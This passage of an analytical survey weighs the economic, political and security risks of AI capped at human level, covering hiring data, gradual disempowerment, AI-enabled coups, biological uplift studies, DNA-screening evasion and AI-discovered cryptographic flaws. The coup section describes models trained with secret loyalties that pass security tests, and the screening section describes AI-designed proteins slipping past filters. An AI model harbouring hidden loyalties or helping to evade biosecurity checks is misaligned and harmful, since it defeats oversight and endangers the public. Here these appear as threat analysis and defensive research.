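- **Education.** Exposed jobs employ more graduates, who may have had other problems since the pandemic. Adjusting for this halves the decline in the most exposed group, relative to the least exposed, from 18 to 9 percentage points. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at college, the adjustment also removes part of AI's effect.
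- **Earlier trends.** Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT. By late 2022 they were back to about their old position relative to other jobs, though, and they have since fallen about 17 points below it.
- **Interest rates.** Rates rose sharply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen argued that this does not explain why young workers suffered most. Adjusting for it barely changes the later results either.
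- **Remote work.** Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the link with AI became much weaker once they accounted for jobs that people can do from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis on their payroll data, and the link remained.

The hardest problem is that national data show a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 in a large government survey, whose estimate is too imprecise to rule out no gap. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. AI is probably reducing the hiring of young people in office work, but these data do not show how large the effect is nationally. Some of the missing jobs may also have moved to new, small companies that ADP's records barely cover.

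The results are plausible given what AI can do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark of well-defined professional tasks on which AI matched or beat professionals almost half the time. AI does much worse on complete projects, such as those in the Remote Labor Index. Companies often give well-defined tasks to their newest staff, so AI would reduce the need for beginners before it could replace other staff.

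US figures for November 2026 show weak hiring without mass unemployment. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that economists had expected 90,000 new jobs, and that revisions removed another 78,000 from the previous two months. But the unemployment rate fell to 4.0 percent. IBTimes UK reports that the labour force had shrunk by about 1.04 million in a year, and people who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed. Retirement and tighter immigration may explain much of that decline.

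So far, the AI boom has also created manual jobs. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) reports that data-centre construction reached a record annual rate of $105.2 billion in October. Factories and construction firms, which had cut jobs in 2025, together added almost 200,000 in the first ten months of 2026. In office work, however, REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November* reports that employment in financial activities has fallen by 129,000 since May 2025, though the figures do not measure how much of this decline AI caused.

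These numbers most resemble the modest scenario, but they are weak evidence against the other two, because Korinek and colleagues start all three from the same position in mid-2026 and almost all the differences between them appear after 2027.

### Would a ceiling soften the blow?

A ceiling could make the replacement of human labour more gradual. Restrepo compares two ways automation might proceed. If chips are plentiful, a job disappears as soon as someone works out how to automate it, and wages can fall suddenly. If the methods already exist but chips are scarce, companies first automate the work that needs the least computation. Total wages then rise throughout the transition, although some workers' wages fall for a time. A ceiling on quality would bring the economy closer to the gradual case, because new models would no longer suddenly make new kinds of work automatable. People could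 also see which jobs AI could not do and train for them with some confidence that the jobs would still exist when they finished.

But a ceiling would not stop companies from using the AI they already have. Korinek and colleagues cite a Census Bureau survey in which only 18 percent of US firms used AI in late 2025. Companies could spend many years finding new uses for a model that never improved, while the cost of running it kept falling. Workers in jobs that AI can already do would gain little from the ceiling.

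Some people fear that stopping at human level would bring the job losses without the abundance they expect from stronger AI. The fear is reasonable if AI is only slightly cheaper than people. When a company replaces a $38.10 worker with a $37 AI system, it saves 3 percent of the wage, while the worker loses all of it. Economists call this "so-so automation". In one such case calculated by Korinek and colleagues, GDP is 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but workers' total income falls. A ceiling on quality should not keep the economy there for long, since the same system might cost $1.56 a few years later. A permanent cap on the number of chips might keep it there by keeping computation expensive, but it would also limit how many workers AI could replace.

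Human-level AI could also produce considerable abundance by itself. In Restrepo's model, once AI does both production and research, output grows (1 + 1/*β*) times as fast as computing power, where *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If 1/*β* is about 0.35, the value Korinek and colleagues use for a similar quantity, and computing power grows by 20 percent a year, output grows by 27 percent a year and doubles in less than three years. Growth this fast requires AI to do physical work as well. A ceiling on capability would still rule out discoveries that large numbers of human-level researchers could never make, and nobody knows how valuable those would be.

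The worst outcome for office workers may be a ceiling that lets AI do most of their work but leaves essential physical work to people. Growth would then be slow because it would be limited by the physical work, while many displaced workers tried to change careers, which is hard to do. In the US data that Korinek and colleagues use, only 19 percent of unemployed cognitive workers who found a job took one outside cognitive work. The displacement could last as long as the ceiling.

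Removing the ceiling might shorten the period in which some human work is still essential, but largely by letting AI take over the remaining jobs. Workers would then depend entirely on what they owned or what others gave them. People who live on their wages could be better off if this period were long than if it were short and followed by great wealth that other people owned.

How painful either outcome is depends on redistribution. In the models' extreme scenario, the economy gains almost three times what cognitive workers lose, and restoring their income would take payments of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined. In the so-so case, doing the same would take 84 percent of the gains. If the labour share eventually approaches zero, temporary help for displaced workers will not be enough. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing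 power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the income from it.

Korinek and colleagues warn that such payments rarely happen without deliberate policy. They point to US regions that lost work to Chinese imports, where the winners mostly did not compensate the losers. Workers replaced by AI might find it even harder to get compensation, because they could no longer apply pressure by striking.

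## Loss of human influence and concentration of power

People can put pressure on a government by striking, and it also depends on them to pay taxes, run its offices, serve in its army and obey most laws voluntarily. If human-level AI did the work, produced the taxable income and guarded the government, rulers could ignore most of the population even if no AI ever disobeyed an order.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humans could lose influence gradually, without anyone intending it. A small group might also use obedient AI to seize power deliberately, which could happen much faster.

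### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues make six claims about the large systems that shape people's lives, mainly the economy, culture and the state:

1. These systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence them through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and also because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
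3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that harm people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can cause failures in the others.
6. If enough of them fail together, people could become unable to command resources or influence events.

The first two claims fit a good deal of history. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on citizens for labour, taxes and military service. A state that needs skilled workers and motivated soldiers has reason to build schools and extend political rights. South Korea and Taiwan invested in education under autocratic governments and became democracies about two generations later. Even a totalitarian state needs people to serve as police,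 and they may refuse orders.

Institutions have often exploited people whose work they needed. Plantation owners depended entirely on enslaved workers but did not serve their interests. Work gives people influence only if they can refuse to do it.

The third claim is harder to test, because no society has yet stopped needing most of its people. Retired people provide a partial test. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensions and health care for them, largely because retired people vote and workers expect to retire one day. A group can therefore keep its influence after it stops working. But retired people are a minority, and the governments that support them still depend on everybody else.

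Competition could push institutions to rely less on people even if nobody wanted this. *Keep The Future Human* gives the example of a chief executive whose competitors use AI to make faster and better decisions. The executive keeps following AI's good advice until the job consists of approving it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. If using an assistant shifts people's work away from their own values, but the teams are more efficient, important work could drift from human values while people are still doing it.

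The fourth claim is easiest to see in culture. An idea that destroys the community holding it has nobody left to spread it, and this has always limited harmful ideas. AI could spread ideas without that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News stories about Sydney became part of later models' training data, and a few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in another company's model. This shows that a pattern can spread partly because AI reproduces it easily. It is weak evidence of anything worse, since Sydney did little harm and companies now usually modify their public models to prevent such behaviour.

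Redistribution illustrates the fifth claim. If workers' share of income falls towards zero, people may depend on the government to distribute the income from AI. The government then gains power over them just as it stops needing their taxes, so solving the economic problem makes the political one worse. The connection can also work in people's favour, because voters who still control the government can use it to secure a share of the companies or the chips. Kulveit and colleagues explain well how failures could spread, but give less reason to think that failures would spread faster than people corrected them.

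The sixth claim covers two very different outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people may be rich and comfortable but have less and less say in what happens. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to get basic necessities, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. Either could be reversible. The argument that they would be permanent depends largely on surveillance and AI security forces that could stop a revolt before it began.

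A ceiling at human level does little to prevent gradual disempowerment, because AI can cause it just by being a cheaper substitute for people. A lower ceiling could help a great deal. If AI could not repair power lines, for instance, the people who did could still threaten to stop, but everyone else would have to hope that those workers used this leverage to help others as well as themselves.

### An economy that needs no people

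Turchin and Denkenberger described a similar end point in 2018. They thought an automated economy could continue without any purpose, as a kind of superintelligence that market forces had created and no single mind directed. It could gradually push people out of existence without attacking them. They compared this to ecology, where competitors that take over a species' niche often endanger it more than predators do. People with a basic income and nothing useful to do might also turn to addictive drugs or entertainment designed by AI, and have fewer children.

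One of Turchin and Denkenberger's examples is ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. A future version could use the money to pay people to spread and improve it, and those people would then earn a living by building a system that excludes them. They suggest that capitalism could in some sense do the same, but that antimonopoly laws and welfare states limit it. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason those limits might not last, since the state that maintains them would also need people less.

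It is less clear whom such an economy would serve. As long as people own and control the companies, production has to satisfy some owner's wishes, even if few other customers have money. The economy could serve nobody only if AI owned property, or if owners lost control of companies that still legally belonged to them. It is much easier to see how it could come to serve a few owners and neglect everyone else. A ceiling on capability would not prevent either outcome if human-level AI and robots could do all the work.

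### The comparison with oil states

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a government that lives on income from AI with a rentier state, which gets most of its money from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing its people. *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (Smith and Waldner) summarises a large literature arguing that oil makes a state more likely to be autocratic, have weak institutions, suffer civil conflict and grow slowly.

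The Intelligence Curse attributes much of this to incentives. Schools and fair courts make people more productive and so increase tax revenue, but a ruler with oil needs only enough workers to extract and export it. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil eventually runs out, which gives rulers some reason to develop the rest of the economy, and an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials.

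Some resource-rich states do serve their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, a drop of 94 percent. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, or 59 percent, and most people remained very poor.

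Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who found that rulers built welfare states when they faced a credible threat of revolt. By that account, Omanis got schools and hospitals because they could endanger the sultan, even though he did not need their taxes. So a government that does not need its people's money will not necessarily neglect them. This is not very reassuring about AI, though, because AI soldiers and surveillance could also remove the threat of revolt.

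Norway managed its oil through good government. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per citizen. But Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy when it found oil. A model described by Princeton University also suggests that starting conditions matter. Regions with more human and social capital before extraction begins are much more likely to develop a varied economy and strong institutions. Even so, a shock such as a fall in commodity prices can push a healthy region into a dependence on its resource that it may have trouble escaping.

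This is moderately good news for established democracies, but Norway is an imperfect test because it gets only about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil, compared with about 75 percent for Saudi Arabia, and so still needs its people's taxes. Drago and Laine suggest watching for a similar shift towards AI revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes of all kinds made up 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue.

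A reader's comment on *The Intelligence Curse* objects that Norway and Congo, another of its examples, differ in too many ways to show that good institutions explain their different outcomes. This objection is fair and also applies to Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The reader also finds the scenario implausible because it seems to assume that AI stops improving just when it can do every job, and that a few actors then control about equally capable systems. A ceiling at human level would create almost exactly those conditions, so the comparison with oil states may suit a world with a ceiling better than one without.

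### Seizing power with obedient AI

A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev, but members of the elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Large conspiracies are also hard to hide. Suppose each person in a plot has a 5 percent chance of exposing it. A plot that needs 50 people then has only an 8 percent chance of staying secret (0.95^50). If AI replaces all but three of them, that chance rises to 86 percent.

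In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could make it easier to seize power:

- **Open loyalty to one leader.** A head of government or a military commander could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that person.
- **Secret loyalty.** Somebody in charge of an AI project could train its models to serve them while appearing to obey the law. Military robots could pass their security tests and then take part in a coup.
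- **Exclusive access.** A few people could control AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking, persuasion or designing weapons.

An elected leader might use human-level AI to remove checks on their power one by one, without a military coup. Turchin and Denkenberger suggested that AI could help the secret service of a nuclear superpower make better use of the armed forces, information and money it already has.

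AI could replace the human support that a coup needs only if it could do the jobs of the people able to stop one, and governments had given it those jobs. A system that writes software but cannot patrol a city would leave a plotter dependent on human soldiers. A few people must also be able to direct the AI without anyone else noticing or intervening. These conditions are easier to meet if one project supplies most of the AI that a government uses.

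Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers write and enforce rules against using AI to seize power, and apply those rules to their own leaders and to senior officials. They say developers should also check models for secret loyalties and give several independent groups access to the most capable systems. Governments, in their view, should set limits on their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects, and buy AI for critical purposes from more than one supplier.

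Training military AI to refuse unlawful orders would replace part of the check that human soldiers provide, but it would fail if a leader could change the law or the training first. Using several suppliers is probably a more robust safeguard, because a plotter would have to corrupt systems from different companies at once. It is expensive, though, and armies usually prefer equipment that works together.

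A ceiling on capability mainly reduces the danger of exclusive access, because no group could have AI far better than everyone else's. A law that exempted the government's own projects would instead give officials abilities that nobody else could legally match. Even without an exemption, the group with the most chips would keep an advantage. The other two dangers would remain almost unchanged, since AI would not need superhuman ability to do the work of a soldier or police officer. Legislatures could use a long ceiling to adopt safeguards, though armies could also automate in that time.

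### Votes, property and resistance

People would not lose their legal rights just because AI took their jobs. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a type of company for AI agents, considers the objection that such companies would speed up disempowerment. It replies that people could still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how people could keep the vote but lose real power. Institutions that treat human deliberation as slow and costly hand more decisions to AI. People then get less practice at making those decisions and eventually can no longer challenge the AI's. The British monarchy shows that formal power can outlast real power, since every law still needs royal assent but no monarch has refused it since 1708. However, Parliament gained its power partly through a civil war,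 the execution of one king and the overthrow of another, so the example is weak evidence that people would lose power without noticing.

Property might protect people better than votes, since shareholders could live on the profits of automation and have an AI adviser invest their money. But that does nothing for people who own little, and it makes owners more dependent on the state that enforces property rights. If they lost their shares, they could not rebuild their savings by working, because their labour would have no value. Kulveit and colleagues also cite England's landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting with most of the wealth.

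Davidson is more optimistic about aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what its users want. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he asks why people could not deal with these problems as they emerged. He points out that people are often selfish and incompetent, and argues that refusing to hand control to better-motivated AI could be a grave mistake. AI advisers could explain complicated laws to citizens, monitor officials, and warn people when they were losing influence.

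Warnings help only if someone acts on them, and governments have responded slowly to decades of clear warnings about climate change. It also matters whose interests the AI serves. An adviser that never disobeys anyone may still help a ministry bypass the public if it is loyal to the ministry. Kulveit and colleagues propose giving people AI delegates to represent them, and measuring how many major business decisions AI makes and how complex laws have become. They admit that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

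A ceiling would make AI advisers more useful as a safeguard. If nobody could build anything better than human-level AI, a citizen's adviser could be about as clever as the government's. The government could still run 10,000 copies for every one the citizen could afford, so people would probably need to pool their resources through unions, parties or newspapers.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would be so passive. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing mainly feedback that makes the problem worse and saying little about organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička also expects the United States, the European Union and China to follow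 different paths, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of influence less likely.

This is a good objection to a smooth decline, but the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. Resistance is most likely to succeed while institutions still need the people resisting. Jedlička also expects people whose incomes depend on AI companies to defend those companies, which could lead to a long conflict between two groups of people. A ceiling would not settle that conflict, although it might give opponents more time to organise before AI took over the remaining essential jobs.

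### Replacement by emulations

People could also disappear if they chose to become brain emulations and the emulations turned out to feel nothing. Turchin and Denkenberger rate this risk as low because many philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, think that "philosophical zombies" are impossible.

A philosophical zombie is usually defined as an exact physical copy of a person that has no experience. Chalmers argues that such a being is possible in principle because we can imagine one without contradiction, while Dennett thinks that people who believe they can imagine one are mistaken. But an emulation is a program running on a computer, not an exact physical copy of a person, so someone can agree with Dennett about zombies and still think that emulations would feel nothing. The philosopher John Searle thought that simulating a brain would not produce a mind, just as simulating a storm would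 not make anything wet.

Chalmers thinks a good emulation would be conscious. He imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. The person's behaviour would never change, so if the chips could not support consciousness, the person's experience would have to fade or vanish without their noticing, which he finds implausible. Supporters of integrated information theory disagree. They hold that consciousness depends on a system's physical structure, and that an ordinary computer has almost no consciousness, whatever program it runs. Asking the emulations would not settle the matter, because an accurate emulation would say it was conscious whether or not it was.

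The risk is probably low for now, mainly because nobody can emulate a human brain. A ceiling could delay emulation if the research were too hard for human-level AI, but it would not rule out the risk, since an emulation need not be more intelligent than the original person. Turchin and Denkenberger also mention a subtler possibility, that emulations do have experiences but their feelings or values differ slightly from the originals. If everyone had been uploaded, there would be no biological people left to compare them with.

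## Faster progress in dangerous science

An obedient human-level AI could help someone who wants to kill a great many people. It could increase this danger by letting more people do what only experts can do now and by speeding up new discoveries.

Human-level AI is enough to spread expert skills, because it can advise people who lack them. Suppose that 30,000 people have the skill to cause a certain biological disaster and that one person in a million would want to. The expected number of people with both the skill and the wish is 0.03, so there is probably no such person. If AI gives the skill to 30 million people, the expected number rises to 30, even without any new invention. Turchin and Denkenberger feared that thousands of amateurs might then cause a "multipandemic", many engineered epidemics at once.

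Many new discoveries come from competent specialists who work on a problem for a long time, so they do not require a better mind. A ceiling on the quality of each AI specialist does not limit how many a company can run. BusinessToday's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that 1,000 copies of Fable converted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a computer-checkable form in 30 hours. That is 30,000 hours of work, or about 15 years for one person. Mathematicians already had the proof, so the example shows how much labour the copies can supply but is not evidence of their originality.

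### Written tests in biology

"Uplift" is how much AI help increases a person's ability to do something dangerous. Most of the evidence comes from biology, and much of that from written tests. For the Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, Jasper Götting and colleagues had virologists write questions about practical laboratory problems. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and no others, so guessing rarely works. Virologists answering questions in their own specialities, with internet access, scored 22.1 percent on average. OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8 percent and beat 94 percent of them. By September 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58 percent on the version that Anthropic uses.

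The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the test measures knowledge relevant to the risk, not the ability to carry out a harmful project from start to finish.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether knowledgeable AI models help people who might not know what to ask. In the study, 57 people without biological training attempted difficult questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use several AI models from 2025. AI raised accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, a little more than tripling it. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

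On the virology test, novices with AI scored 27.7 percent, compared with 5.1 percent for novices without it and 22.2 percent for experts. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help. Nearly 90 percent of the novices with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from AI on one long virology task. They had given everyone the paper that described the method, so nobody had to search for it. This suggests that AI helps novices partly by finding the right source, although errors in how they set up the task make the result less reliable. The study was also small, since only ten people answered all the written questions.

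### What novices managed in a laboratory

The best evidence on practical skills comes from a trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on harmless tasks that stood in for the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

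AI made no clear difference to how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). AI may have helped in smaller ways. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69 percent of them learned to grow cells, compared with 55 percent of the others. Combining all the tasks, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues estimate that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

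The written tests and the laboratory trial gave different results partly because they measure different things. An expert who writes a test question has already noticed what went wrong and described it in the right terms, while a novice in the laboratory has to do both before the AI can help. The models in the trial also often suggested the wrong materials, and novices had little chance of noticing. Some of the work requires manual skill and knowing what healthy cells look like, which may explain why both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

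Better knowledge also helps less when a procedure has many stages. Suppose a project has five stages and a novice has a 60 percent chance of getting through each. The chance of finishing is about 8 percent. If AI raises the chance at one stage to 90 percent but does nothing for the other four, the chance of finishing rises only to about 12 percent. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s killed nobody.

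AI has a similar problem when it runs the equipment itself. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites a study in which AI agents operated a powerful type of microscope. Agents that answered questions about the field well were not reliably competent at laboratory work.

The trial is still weak evidence that AI is safe. So few people finished that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its models are also more than a year old, and many participants used them badly; 40 percent of those with AI never showed it a picture of their work. But the trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without being noticed.

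Novices may also be less of a concern than experts in neighbouring fields. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that uplift depends on what the user already knows, and that these experts may use AI to fill the gaps in their knowledge. A trained biologist already has the practical skills that the novices lacked and can better recognise bad advice. There are far fewer trained biologists than novices, but many more than there are specialists in any one dangerous pathogen.

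### What developers conclude

Anthropic judges its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use *known* weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the rare experts that a well-funded team would need to develop a *new* weapon. The thresholds correspond closely to spreading existing skills and making new discoveries.

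In September 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having passed the lower threshold, though it was not certain that the model had. Anthropic decided that the model had not passed the higher threshold, because it had few new ideas and poor strategic judgment, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Specialists who tested the model found that some of its figures were guesses, and that it understated practical obstacles until somebody challenged it.

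One of Anthropic's exercises supports the concern about people in neighbouring fields. Five biologists, each working with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the five were experts in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from them. The best of the other teams beat one of the experts' teams on every measure. Five teams are too few to establish much, and none had to test its plan in a field, but the result suggests that AI can already make up for much of a missing speciality in work done on paper.

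In June, Anthropic called the decision about new weapons "much less clear" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-funded attackers. In November, it tested Mythos 5.2 in another 16-hour exercise. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agrees that the model falls short of the higher threshold but complains that Anthropic has not explained what score would reach it. This is a serious weakness in the method, because small improvements could add up to pass the threshold without any one test showing it.

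An AI capped at human level could still provide either kind of help. A system that matched good professionals in most fields would be above the lower threshold and would have the judgment that Anthropic found missing in Mythos 5.1.

### Screening orders for DNA

Many biological projects depend on buying DNA from companies that make it to order, so screening those orders is a good way to stop an attacker. Many of the companies use software to compare orders with known dangerous sequences. In a 2025 study in *Science* led from Microsoft, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues used freely available AI protein-design software to generate tens of thousands of altered versions of 72 harmful proteins. The changes were meant to preserve what each protein does while making its sequence look different, and the screening software missed many of the altered versions.

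The researchers warned the makers of the screening software before publishing and helped to improve it. The updated programs caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. The study took place only on computers, so it did not show that any of the altered proteins would be harmful in practice. Anthropic plans to drop one of its own tests, in which a model designs DNA to get past screening, for a similar reason. A design can pass the test without being likely to work.

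The study is encouraging because defenders found a weakness first and fixed most of it within months. But a system that catches 97 percent of orders still misses some, and an attacker can avoid screening by ordering from a company that doesn't do it. Laws requiring every supplier to screen would help against both today's models and human-level AI, because an attacker would still need the physical material.

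### Mirror life

Scientists can sometimes recognise a danger well before anyone can create it. The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, while DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can make some of these molecules in mirror image, and a few researchers hoped eventually to build a whole mirror-image bacterium.

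In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules and might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. If it could find enough food, it might spread widely and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Some of the scientists had worked towards mirror cells. The group thought such a cell was at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody create one unless strong evidence showed it would be safe.

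Nobody can test the warning about mirror bacteria directly without making them. The bacteria might grow too poorly to survive outside a laboratory, and broad restrictions could hold back useful work on mirror-image medicines, which cannot reproduce. But the precaution would prevent little useful work, because the scientists oppose only the creation of mirror organisms and research that leads directly to them.

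AI could reduce the time available to agree on rules. Suppose building a mirror cell would take ten years, with four spent on design and analysis and six on experiments. If many AI copies made the design and analysis almost instant, the work would still take about six years. The experiments would limit the speedup, but the warning time would still fall by about 40 percent. The same copies could also search for other dangers of this kind, though this would need care because a list of newly discovered dangers would also be useful to an attacker.

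### New attacks on cryptography

The clearest case of AI making a potentially dangerous discovery comes from cryptography, where experiments on living cells do not slow research. HAWK was a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It was a candidate for a US standard that would resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how one researcher, working with the model Claude Mythos Preview, found a much better attack on it in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

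The researcher knew theoretical computer science but did not specialize in this type of cryptography, and gave mostly practical advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several AI agents did the work. Earlier research had shown that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would make an attack possible, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find one in HAWK. One agent rejected the key idea too early, a second worked out how to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected number of steps from 2^64 to 2^38, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break.

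This is good evidence that a small group of AI agents at about the level of top experts can make a discovery that human experts had missed. It doesn't show that the agents could have found something beyond human reach, since people might have found the same symmetry with more time. So a ceiling at the level of the best human cryptographers might not have prevented the discovery.

The same project produced a faster attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher, though the attack remains completely impractical. The model took about a week to find it, and two researchers then needed almost a month to become confident that the method was right. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains why the AES result was harder to check than the HAWK attack. Anyone can run the HAWK attack against a small key and see whether it works, whereas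 the AES result is an argument about a calculation too large to perform. The most dangerous discoveries may therefore be among the easiest to check, because people can test a practical attack by running it.

HAWK was not yet in use, so the discovery did no harm. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced a more worrying discovery. They said that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They named no algorithms, and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newest US standards for resisting quantum computers.

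The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had called the threat "significant" for systems that protect sensitive information, while three US agencies had said in a statement that they found no immediate and widespread threat. Both assessments can be true if the attack is expensive or slow, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid.

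Defenders were fortunate that cryptographers had already spent years preparing replacements to guard against quantum computers. Organisations now have to install them much sooner than they had planned. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own deadline forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Many hospitals, banks and public offices will find it harder than an AI company does to switch so quickly. The replacements also won't protect messages that an attacker has already intercepted and stored, and could decrypt later.

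Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA asked both companies to suspend their research into these weaknesses. The companies replied that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same things. This is persuasive if adversaries have models nearly as good, and the fact that two companies made similar discoveries independently suggests that others could too. If no adversary is close, a pause would give defenders time to replace the old systems before more people learned how to break them. BusinessToday's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI* reports that the companies are restricting access to the findings and adding safeguards against the use of their models for such attacks.

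### Software flaws

Ordinary software contains many more weaknesses than cryptography does, and AI has become very good at finding them. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to reach that level. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

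More than 100,000 security flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed close to 1.4 percent.

Because the share of flaws that attackers exploit held steady, the number they exploit must have grown about as fast as the total. At 1.4 percent, attackers exploit about 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, compared with fewer than 700 the year before. The figures could understate the problem, because attackers do not report the flaws they find, and some of the newly recorded ones may become useful to them later. But most of these flaws existed before AI found them, so software will be safer than it was if defenders repair them.

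Software flaws take longer to repair than to find. Anthropic keeps a public list of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the people responsible, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4 percent were marked as fixed, although some of the others may have been fixed without the list showing it.

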